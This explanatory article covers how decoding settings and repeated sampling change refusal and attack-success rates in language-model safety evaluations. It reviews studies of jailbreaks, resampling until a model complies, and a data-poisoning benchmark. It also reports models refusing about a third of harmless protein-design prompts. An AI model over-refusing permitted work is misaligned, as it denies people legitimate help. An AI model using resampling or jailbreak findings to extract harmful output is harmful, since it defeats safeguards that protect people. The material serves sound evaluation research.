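# Sampling, greedy decoding and the reproducibility of language model safety evaluations

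## How does a language model choose its words, and what does a safety evaluation record?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it calculates the probability of every possible next word or word fragment. A second piece of software, the decoder, picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Companies train their chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. To check whether the training worked, they and outside researchers run safety evaluations, in which they send the model a list of harmful requests and report what percentage it refused or answered.

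The decoder usually picks words at random, favouring more probable ones. The same model can therefore refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next, which changes the reported percentage. How much the percentage can change depends on how the decoder picks words and what the evaluator counts.

### From scores to words

Models work on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems. For each token the model computes a raw score, or logit, from all the text so far: the instructions, the user's request and whatever part of the answer already exists. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

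$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between scores and spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service program with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token gets 64% of the probability at temperature 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2, but the ranking of the four tokens doesn't change.

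Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and needs no random numbers. Evaluators usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. Since the formula would then divide by zero, software treats the setting as a special case and simply takes the top token. (If two tokens tie exactly, a fixed rule decides, typically the lower position in the vocabulary.)

Sampling picks the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities. In effect, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The generator starts from a number called the seed, so the decoder makes the same picks every time if the seed and the probabilities are the same.

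Sampling from the entire vocabulary can produce incoherent text, because softmax gives every token some probability, including thousands that make no sense in context. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes the two standard remedies. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and sample from them. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling and observed that the number of tokens holding most of the probability can range from one to about a thousand, so a fixed k doesn't suit every step.

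Evaluators cannot always choose among these methods. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p. OpenRouter, a service with a similar purpose, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Ignored settings are more likely to mislead an evaluator, who can set the temperature to zero, get no error, and report sampled responses as greedy ones.

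### One token between refusal and compliance

Suppose someone sends a model a harmful request, and only two first tokens are possible. One opens a refusal and has a score of 2. The other opens a compliant answer and has a score of 1. At temperature 1 the probability of compliance is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} = \frac{2.72}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.27$$

At temperature 0.5 the scores become 4 and 2, and the probability of complying falls to 7.39/(54.60 + 7.39), about 12%. At temperature 2 it rises to about 38%. Under greedy decoding the model never complies, because it always picks the option with the higher score, which here is refusal (2 against 1).

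Truncation can have the same effect as greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the refusal token has 73% of the probability. With top-p at 0.7, that token reaches the threshold alone, so the decoder discards the compliant token and the model refuses every time. With top-p at 0.95, a common setting, the decoder keeps both tokens and the model still complies 27% of the time. An evaluator who reports only the temperature therefore omits a setting that can change the result.

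If we swap the two scores, greedy decoding complies every time, while sampling at temperature 1 still refuses 27% of the time. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of this kind, in which the open model Vicuna-7B responds to a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past the model's refusal training. "Sure" was by far the most probable token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" were still among the top tokens, and drawing one of them would lead the model to reject the request.

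The first token can shape an answer of hundreds of tokens because every token the decoder picks becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions without safety training and found that the probabilities differed most over the first few tokens of the answer. Even the models without safety training became less harmful when the experimenters wrote the opening of a refusal for them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to a general tendency to continue whatever has begun, which would make a model continue a harmful opening as readily as a refusal.

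Still, the two-token picture exaggerates the effect of sampling on refusals. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that 87 of the 91 refusals Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave under greedy decoding on one benchmark of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I". When they sampled at temperature 2, a very high setting, 43% of the responses to requests it had refused differed from the greedy wording within the first four tokens. Yet about 93% of the sampled responses on that benchmark still counted as refusals. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so when sampling doesn't produce the most probable wording, it often produces another refusal.

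### From a prompt set to a percentage

The same study shows what an evaluation consists of. The table follows one model through it, under greedy decoding.

| Step | What the evaluator does | In the study by Howard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | Chooses the requests | JailbreakBench: 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart |
| Response | Runs the model under stated settings | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, greedy decoding, at most 128 new tokens |
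| Verdict | Has a judge label each response | Three classifier models vote on whether it is a refusal; two votes decide |
| Percentage | Counts | 91 of the 100 harmful requests refused: 91% |

The last figure is a refusal rate, the share of prompts that the model declined. Studies of jailbreaks more often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the judge counts as answered. The name is slightly misleading because the rate counts requests rather than individual attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If an evaluator tries a request fifty times and one response is unsafe, many studies record one success out of one. To interpret an attack success rate, the reader therefore needs to know how many responses each request was allowed. With one response per request, it is a single-response rate.

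A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. XSTest, a widely used prompt set, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

A response that does not refuse a request is not necessarily harmful, so the 9 requests Qwen2.5 did not refuse may not all have got harmful answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labelled refusal and harm separately for a model without chat training. Of the responses to unsafe XSTest prompts that were not refusals, the judge labelled 62% harmful, a label that also covered responses that only repeated the request or began to comply. Refusal and harm can also occur in the same answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies a model)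 describes a response that declined to name a dose for injecting a drug and then gave details of how to make the injection safer.

Evaluators draw the lines in different places:

- *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives its judge three labels: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. An evasive answer counts as a refusal.
- *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merges these into "refused" and "complied" for most of its analysis.
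- *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) keeps partial compliance as a category of its own. It also separates out 58 refusals that came from the service hosting a model, with no text from the model at all.

A response that refuses and then helps a little could be classed as a refusal or as compliance, depending on whose scheme is used. The judge can also apply a scheme wrongly, which adds further variation.

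Anthropic avoids part of the problem by reporting a harmless response rate, the share of responses that did not facilitate the requested harm, whether or not they contained a refusal. For Claude Fable 5.1, this rate was 94.67% (±0.73 points) when testers used the programming interface directly and 99.53% on Anthropic's consumer website, where the company adds standing instructions. Over-refusal was 0% through the interface and 0.34% on the website. For the same model, the choice of setup alone reduced the share of harmful responses from about one in 19 to about one in 200.

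### A single verdict is a single draw

Behind each verdict lies a quantity that the evaluator does not see. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given those before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up such products over a fixed list of refusal phrases to get the probability that a model refuses. The same reasoning gives the compliance probability of a harmful prompt $x$, the chance that one sampled response to it is unsafe:

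$$c(x) = \sum_{\text{unsafe } y} \; \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every unsafe response $y$ and uses the token probabilities after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. Nobody can compute it in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of only 20 tokens. Evaluators can instead sample some responses and count the unsafe ones.

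In the two-token example, if every answer that opens with compliance turns out to be unsafe, $c$ is 0.27 at temperature 1 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5. Under strict greedy decoding, $c$ can only be 0 or 1. An evaluator who samples once at temperature 1 will record "refused" 73% of the time. For a prompt with a compliance probability of 0.01, they would record "refused" 99% of the time, so one verdict is not enough to tell the two prompts apart. How much this matters in practice depends on the prompts and settings. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that verdicts from one response agreed with verdicts from many 92.5% of the time.

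Random variation in individual responses partly averages out over a whole prompt set. The single-response rate estimates the mean of the compliance probabilities, but quite different sets of probabilities can have the same mean. If 100 prompts each have a compliance probability of 0.27, the rate should be about 27%, and different prompts will get unsafe answers each time the evaluation is repeated. The rate should also be about 27% if 27 of the prompts always get an unsafe answer and the other 73 never do, but then the same 27 will get one every time.

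Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift of this sort in real models. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 malicious requests from two Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 decoding settings. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to get an unsafe answer, while others went from almost no chance of getting one to a small chance. The single-response rate did not show these changes, because it stayed near 20% at almost every setting except the highest temperatures.

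### What counts as reproducing a result

People who ask whether an evaluation is reproducible may have any of three things in mind.

Evaluators may want the same responses again, token for token. Hydari and Iqbal show why fixing the seed can achieve this. Two copies of a model given the same text compute the same probabilities. If their random number generators are also in the same state, they draw the same number and pick the same token, so their text stays identical at every later step. This works only if the scores come out identical each time, which hosted services often cannot guarantee. For the same reason, some variation remains at temperature zero. Exact repetition is useful for finding bugs and checking records, but it adds no information about the compliance probability. If a seed produces a refusal in the two-token example, it will produce the same refusal in a thousand reruns,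 and the chance of compliance under a new seed will still be 27%.

They may instead want a similar percentage from new draws, made with the same model, prompts, settings and judge but a different seed. Howard and colleagues made such draws when they ran every sampling temperature with ten seeds. Individual verdicts will differ, so the question is how close the percentages should be.

The most demanding test of reproducibility is whether another team reaches the same conclusion with its own setup, and a result can fail it even when every original number was correct. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the decoding settings made open models much more likely to give harmful answers. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, but separated the effect of the settings from the effect of drawing many responses and keeping the worst. With one response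 per request, most of the increase disappeared, which partly contradicts the original claim.

Results from a single organisation can also be hard to compare. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those in its earlier system cards because it routinely updates the evaluation, so a reader who compares two cards may be looking at results from two different tests. There is no settled convention for handling this. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on draft guidance. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

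## How often does a model change its mind about the same harmful request?

In *The Instability of Safety*, revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four open models, and a judge gave each response a verdict. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one verdict. These figures count requests where one response in 20 differed together with requests where the model was close to evenly split. They also depend on how many responses each request received and how many kinds of verdict the judge could give.

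### The experiment and its two measures

Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. All four are small by current standards, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Larsen took 491 requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, both public collections, and sent them without jailbreak text. Each model responded to every request at temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature and no top-k or top-p truncation. This produced 20 responses per request from each model, and 70,080 in all.

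Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified every response as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with caveats or warnings) or compliance. For some analyses of Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The choice of judge matters a little, since the flip rate on the same Llama 3.1 8B responses was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with the Claude judge. The figures below come from the Claude judge unless stated otherwise.

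The flip rate is the share of prompts that got at least two different verdicts. The Safety Stability Index measures how lopsided the verdicts on a single prompt were:

$$\text{SSI}(x) = \frac{\max(n_{\text{refuse}},\, n_{\text{partial}},\, n_{\text{comply}})}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses to prompt $x$, and the numerator is the count of the most common verdict. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer scores 0.95, but both prompts count as flips.

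Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a verdict. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts flipped but only 10.2% were unstable. About three in five prompts that flipped therefore still got the same verdict at least 16 times out of 20.

### Flips at one temperature and across all 20 settings

Each of the first four columns of figures shows how many prompts flipped across the five seeds at one temperature. The last column pools all 20 responses.

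| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

The average flip rate at a single temperature rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Most evaluations use one temperature, so these rates are closer to what an evaluator would see than the headline range of 18 to 28%. Llama's rate more than quadruples between temperatures 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's is already near its maximum at 0.3. The flips at temperature 0 come from small numerical differences between runs and from a judge that sometimes labels identical text differently.

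Compliance did not rise with the number of flips. The share of compliant responses was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests this may be because some of the less coherent answers did not address the request.

The last column is higher than the others for two reasons. It mixes temperatures, so a prompt that a model always refused at 0 and always answered at 1 would count as a flip even if the seed made no difference. It also gives each prompt 20 chances to produce an odd verdict instead of five. Suppose a prompt has a compliance probability of 0.1 and the judge uses two verdicts. The chance of seeing both verdicts is

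$$1 - 0.9^{5} - 0.1^{5} \approx 41\%$$

with five responses, and about 88% with 20. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of AI agents on clinical tasks, therefore reports pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that differ, alongside its version of the flip rate. For a prompt with compliance probability $c$, two responses disagree with probability $2c(1-c)$, which is 18% in this example however many responses the evaluator collects. Unlike flip rates, pairwise disagreement can be compared across studies with different numbers of runs.

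### Three verdicts or two

Many benchmarks have no category for partial answers, so Larsen recalculated the flip rate without one. It fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

Comparing the three figures shows that the most common change was between refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as compliance removes only the prompts that moved between partial and full compliance, which make up 24.9 − 17.8 = 7.1% of all prompts. Counting them as refusals removes only the prompts that moved between refusal and partial answers, which make up 13.5%. That leaves 4.3% of prompts on which the same model refused outright at least once and complied fully at least once. If "the model changed its mind" means a swing from refusal to full compliance, this last figure is the relevant one, and it is about a sixth of the headline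 rate.

Among the 454 prompt-model pairs with at least one compliant response, the median number of attempts that someone would need before the first compliance is 2. Larsen concludes from this that attackers could exploit the variation in responses even on prompts that models usually refuse. But an expected wait of two attempts corresponds to compliance in half of the responses, so the models answered many of these prompts readily.

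### Why flips gather on borderline requests

A prompt is likely to flip only if both verdicts have a real chance of occurring. With two possible verdicts and five responses, a prompt with a compliance probability of 0.01 flips about 5% of the time, and a prompt at 0.5 flips about 94% of the time. Flips would therefore be most common among prompts whose compliance probability is not close to 0 or 1, even if the model had the same randomness at every step for every prompt.

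Larsen found a pile of this kind in requests related to copyright, such as requests to reproduce a protected passage:

| Category | Prompts | Mean stability index | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

The models complied with 45.9% of the copyright requests, the highest rate of any category. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but may leave it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful at all. That seems plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

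These category figures are rough. The data had no category labels, so Larsen assigned them afterwards by searching the prompts for keywords, and 292 prompts matched none. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable, but with so few prompts the true share could still be as high as 18%. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply about 132 unstable prompts, but the largest share Larsen gives for any one model, 14.3% for Llama 3.1 8B under the Llama judge, amounts to 125. The difference might come from prompts that matched two categories and were counted twice.

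The copyright result is too large for these problems to explain. The headline rate should be read with it in mind, because much of the severe instability seems to involve requests for song lyrics and book passages rather than requests about weapons or poisons. An evaluator who drops copyright requests should expect a more stable benchmark.

Other signs of a borderline request were weaker. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable (a correlation of 0.18 with the index), and prompts of several sentences slightly less so (−0.21). A simple statistical model using such surface features ranked a random unstable prompt above a random stable one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larsen also reports that prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70 depending on the model. This is partly arithmetic,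 because when a model refuses most prompts nearly every time, any prompt with some compliance is likely to have mixed verdicts.

All the requests were direct, so the flip rates may not apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak that moves a request from near-certain refusal towards a 50% chance of refusal would raise the flip rate, and one that works nearly every time would lower it.

### How well one response matches the majority

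To estimate how often a single response gives the wrong verdict, Larsen treated the majority verdict as correct and measured how often smaller samples agreed with it. This analysis covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama judge. The table shows agreement with the majority of the five responses at each temperature.

| Temperature | One response | Majority of three responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
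| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen also pooled responses across temperatures and compared smaller samples with the majority of all 20 responses. One response agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, three 95.1%, five 96.3% and ten 97.8%. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one response under greedy decoding, three at low temperature, all five at higher temperatures, and ten when temperatures are mixed.

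Agreement with such a majority is a weak test of correctness, because the response being tested helps decide the majority. If a model is exactly as likely to comply with a prompt as to refuse it, there is no correct verdict, yet a single response will match the majority of its own group of five about 69% of the time. When all five responses are used, agreement is 100% by construction. The chance that a randomly drawn response matches the majority equals the prompt's stability index, so the one-response column of the table is just the average index and adds no separate evidence that one response is enough.

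Taking the majority response also hides the rare unsafe answers that safety evaluators may care about most. If a model complies one time in ten, at least three of five responses will be refusals 99% of the time, and the majority standard treats the occasional harmful answer as a sampling error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of a different set of harmful requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding. When it answered each one 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

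The 98.7% for greedy decoding measures only how consistently greedy responses agree with each other. Someone who uses the same model at temperature 1 may well see a different mix of verdicts.

### Larger models, closed models and over-refusal

Larsen's result at temperature zero holds up fairly well on other small models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeated greedy runs of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of which Larsen also tested. They used harmful requests and harmless ones on similar themes, some of them disguised with look-alike characters, and 1.0 to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed on a rerun. Larsen's 5 to 12% is close to this when converted to a comparison between two runs. Larsen's figure covers five runs, and if one verdict in five differs from the rest, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so Larsen's rates imply a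 pairwise disagreement of at least 2 to 5%.

Evidence from closed models is more mixed. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful prompts to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 (a large open model) five times each at temperature zero. No safety verdict changed, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording. The upper limit of their 95% confidence interval for the rate of newly unsafe prompts is 1.0%, well below Larsen's lowest figure.

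Model size may explain the difference, but the two tests also differ in ways that would produce it on their own. Zhou and colleagues took prompts from the same two collections as Larsen but kept only those about physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, which excluded the copyright requests. Their judge also classified each response only by whether it gave operationally useful harmful content, so a change from a refusal to a hedged partial answer would often not be counted.

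Rewording the prompts had a much larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues paraphrased the same requests, translated them into Chinese, mixed the two languages or framed them indirectly, 5 to 13% of the prompts that had drawn a safe response in their original wording drew an unsafe one in at least one version, across five models. Models also refused at least one rewording of 6 to 18% of the harmless XSTest prompts they had originally answered. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of reworded prompts but failed to refuse at least one version of about a third of the originals. These "at least one" figures would grow with more rewordings, just as flip rates grow with more runs.

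Other tests did find flips in closed models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran about 90 prompts on GPT-4o, the open model GPT-OSS-20B and two smaller models, first three times each at temperature zero and then up to 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts stayed free of failures in the longer series. A longer series gives each prompt more chances to fail, so some of that drop is inevitable. Not every failure was a safety failure, either. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature zero were incoherent text.

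Newer models can also refuse a borderline prompt in some runs but not others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. Under supposedly deterministic settings, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 at a later date. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on its website and never through the API. One prompt isn't enough to estimate how common this inconsistency is, but the results show that it isn't limited to small models.

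The steadiest results come from a study of over-refusal, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It gave 19 mostly frontier models 141 prompts about protein design, a third of them about harmless human proteins, and collected five responses to each at temperature 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different refusal verdicts in only 6 of 703 matched trials. If each model's verdicts had varied much from run to run, the two models would have disagreed more often. Assuming independent responses, two runs of the same model disagree at most 0.9% of the time on average, and at most about 2% of prompts would get different verdicts across five runs.

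Yet both models refused about a third of the harmless prompts, and they refused the same ones nearly every time. Weidener and colleagues report that 99.8% of refusals from Anthropic's models cited safety policy, and they suspect these were a small set of standard responses, possibly from filters around the model. A filter that checked only the prompt would give the same result for every seed, so the consistency may come from the service rather than from the model's own sampling.

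Larsen's flip rates are therefore best read as results for small open models on a prompt set with many borderline requests. Larger deployed systems can be far more consistent, though some still give inconsistent responses to the same prompt.

### How verdicts can change while the total stays put

Suppose 100 of Larsen's 876 prompts each have a compliance probability of 0.5 and the model always refuses the rest. A run will produce about 50 unsafe answers, or 5.7%. In a second run, about 50 of the 100 borderline prompts will get a different verdict, but roughly 25 will go from refusal to compliance and 25 the other way, so the total will typically change by only about 7 prompts, or 0.8 percentage points.

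If a model complies with a prompt with probability $c$, then between two runs it is as likely to switch from refusal to compliance, with probability $(1-c)c$, as from compliance to refusal, with probability $c(1-c)$. This holds for every prompt as long as only the random draws change. If $D$ verdicts change between the runs, the total number of compliant responses therefore typically changes by about $\sqrt{D}$.

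Real evaluations behave much like this. In the greedy reruns by Zhang and colleagues, the difference between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts varied by only 1 to 6 percentage points over four to eight repeats. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed six times, but each model was the one that refused in three of those cases, so both had an overall refusal rate of 75.0%. Broadwater found that average failure rates barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of the four models.

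Differences between runs cancel out less when there are few prompts. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) scored models on a 100-point scale using only eight scenarios, each a conversation of several turns. For models with their safety training intact, the score from one run typically differed by 8.3 points from the score over ten runs. With nine runs the gap shrank to 0.9 points, though a small gap is expected because those nine runs are among the ten.

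Flips also don't cancel out when something pushes the verdicts in one direction. When Zhou and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese, 24 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts went from safe to unsafe and only 2 went back. If those 26 flips had been random, the number of unsafe verdicts would have changed by about 5. It rose by 22, which increased the share of unsafe answers by 5.9 percentage points.

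## Does greedy decoding make a model look safer than it is?

In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) describe greedy decoding as the dominant method in jailbreak research, although chat services usually sample. They argue that published results therefore overstate safety. This is sometimes true when each request gets only one response. But greedy decoding can also make a model look less safe than it is, and in some experiments it made almost no difference.

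### How greedy decoding rounds

Suppose that a model's whole answer is a single token, either "refuse" or "comply". Greedy decoding picks the more probable one, so the model complies whenever its compliance probability is above one half. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this as rounding. A prompt at 0.3 counts as 0, and a prompt at 0.7 counts as 1. For $n$ prompts with compliance probabilities $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

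$$\text{greedy rate} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } c_i > 1/2}{n}, \qquad \text{expected single-response rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$$

The table applies both formulas to two invented sets of 100 prompts.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with compliance probability 0.02 | 80 | 80 |
| Prompts at 0.3 | 15 | 5 |
| Prompts at 0.7 | 0 | 15 |
| Prompts at 0.9 | 5 | 0 |
| Attack success rate under greedy decoding | 5% | 15% |
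| Expected attack success rate under sampling | 10.6% | 13.6% |

In Set A, sampling would produce an average of 6.1 unsafe answers from the 95 prompts below one half, and greedy decoding misses all of them. It adds only 0.5 unsafe answers by rounding the other five prompts up from 0.9 to 1, so the model looks about twice as safe as it is. In Set B, greedy decoding misses 3.1 unsafe answers but adds 4.5 by rounding up the 15 prompts at 0.7, so the model looks slightly less safe than it is. If the sets described two models, greedy decoding would make the second look three times as unsafe as the first, when it is really about 1.3 times as unsafe.

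Greedy decoding tends to make a model look safer than it is when the model refuses most requests most of the time. It tends to exaggerate the success rate of a jailbreak that usually works but sometimes fails. However, the overall compliance rate does not determine whether greedy decoding overstates or understates compliance. If 70 prompts have a compliance probability of 0.95, 30 have 0.35, and greedy decoding gives the more likely outcome for each, the greedy rate is 70% and the sampled rate is 77%. Greedy decoding then understates compliance even though both rates are well above one half.

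### When the rounding rule fails

Real answers have many tokens, and picking the most probable token at each step, as greedy decoding does, may not lead to the most probable verdict. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and with "I", "Sorry" or "As" 20% of the time each, and only "Sure" leads to compliance. The model is more likely to refuse than comply, but the greedy answer complies because the probability of refusal is split among three openings.

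The same thing can happen later in the answer. Suppose the most probable first token has a probability of 0.55 and leads to a refusal 60% of the time, while the alternative always leads to compliance. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token and then refuses. Under sampling, it complies with probability 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.67.

Lowering the temperature can also make a model less safe. In the example with four openings, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities before the decoder rescales them. "Sure" then has a weight of 0.16, against 0.12 for the three refusals together, and the compliance probability rises from 0.4 to 0.57. *Q-resafe* (2025) gives an example in which the answer was safe at temperature 0.9 and unsafe at 0.7. That could be the same effect, but it could also be chance. If the compliance probability were 0.3 at both temperatures, a single response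 at each would still give "safe, then unsafe" 21% of the time.

The rounding rule is therefore a rough guide to the direction of the error. The error should be small when most compliance probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, because rounding then changes them little. Safety training may push the probabilities toward these extremes. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that alignment training can reduce the variation between sampled answers, although they studied general benchmarks rather than refusals.

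### Experiments that tried both

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made an early check in *Jailbroken*. They ran their main tests of GPT-4 at temperature 0 to limit noise from decoding, then repeated the three most effective jailbreaks at temperature 1 with five responses per prompt. The prompt set contained 32 harmful requests.

| Jailbreak | Unsafe at temperature 0 | Unsafe at temperature 1 |
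|---|---|---|
| Most effective | 94% | 84% |
| Second | 75% | 76% |
| Third | 69% | 74% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the results are qualitatively the same, and the ranking did not change. But the top jailbreak scored 10 points lower under sampling. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because an average over 160 responses would typically be off by at most 3 points. In this case, greedy decoding made GPT-4 look less safe than sampling did. Beyer and colleagues also note that an attack prompt that works under greedy decoding may not work reliably under sampling.

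*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports the largest experiment on temperature. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. The experiment combined nine models from six families with three precisions (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. It covered 161 configurations, with about 2,000 responses for each and about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged the responses.

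Temperature mainly affected individual verdicts. At temperature 1, the flip rate reached 53.0% among the more vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Under the rounding rule, this implies that many prompts had intermediate compliance probabilities and that the errors from rounding up and down roughly cancelled. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran 49 decoding settings, the average similarly changed little.

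Quantization usually did little harm. At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also calculated an index of whether quantization and temperature together do more damage than their separate effects would predict. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, meaning less damage than predicted, so evaluators have little reason to worry that the two amplify each other.

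*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of data poisoning, found that attacks succeeded at almost the same rate under greedy decoding and sampling. In these attacks, someone slips a few doctored examples into a model's training data so that the model inserts a chosen item, such as a year or a country, into its writing. Across three models and 16 versions of the attack, the item appeared in 38.4% of texts under greedy decoding and 38.9% under sampling at temperature 0.7. For a given model and version, the two rates differed by 1.8 percentage points on average, and the combinations ranked in nearly the same order under both methods (a rank correlation of 0.991).

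This is good evidence that the choice of decoding doesn't always matter, but weak evidence about refusals. The models Sun and colleagues studied wrote texts of around 500 words and could mention the item anywhere in them, whereas a refusal depends much more on the first few tokens.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answer depended on the model. The team fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on harmless data, repeated the training with five seeds, and tested each result on 440 unsafe requests. The Llama versions always fulfilled more requests on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while temperature made no discernible difference to the Mistral versions. Even for Llama, the ranges across training seeds overlapped between the two temperatures, so a team that had trained only one model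 might have concluded the opposite.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They report that greedy decoding consistently underestimated how often the models gave toxic answers. Beyer and colleagues cite this experiment for their claim of excessive optimism.

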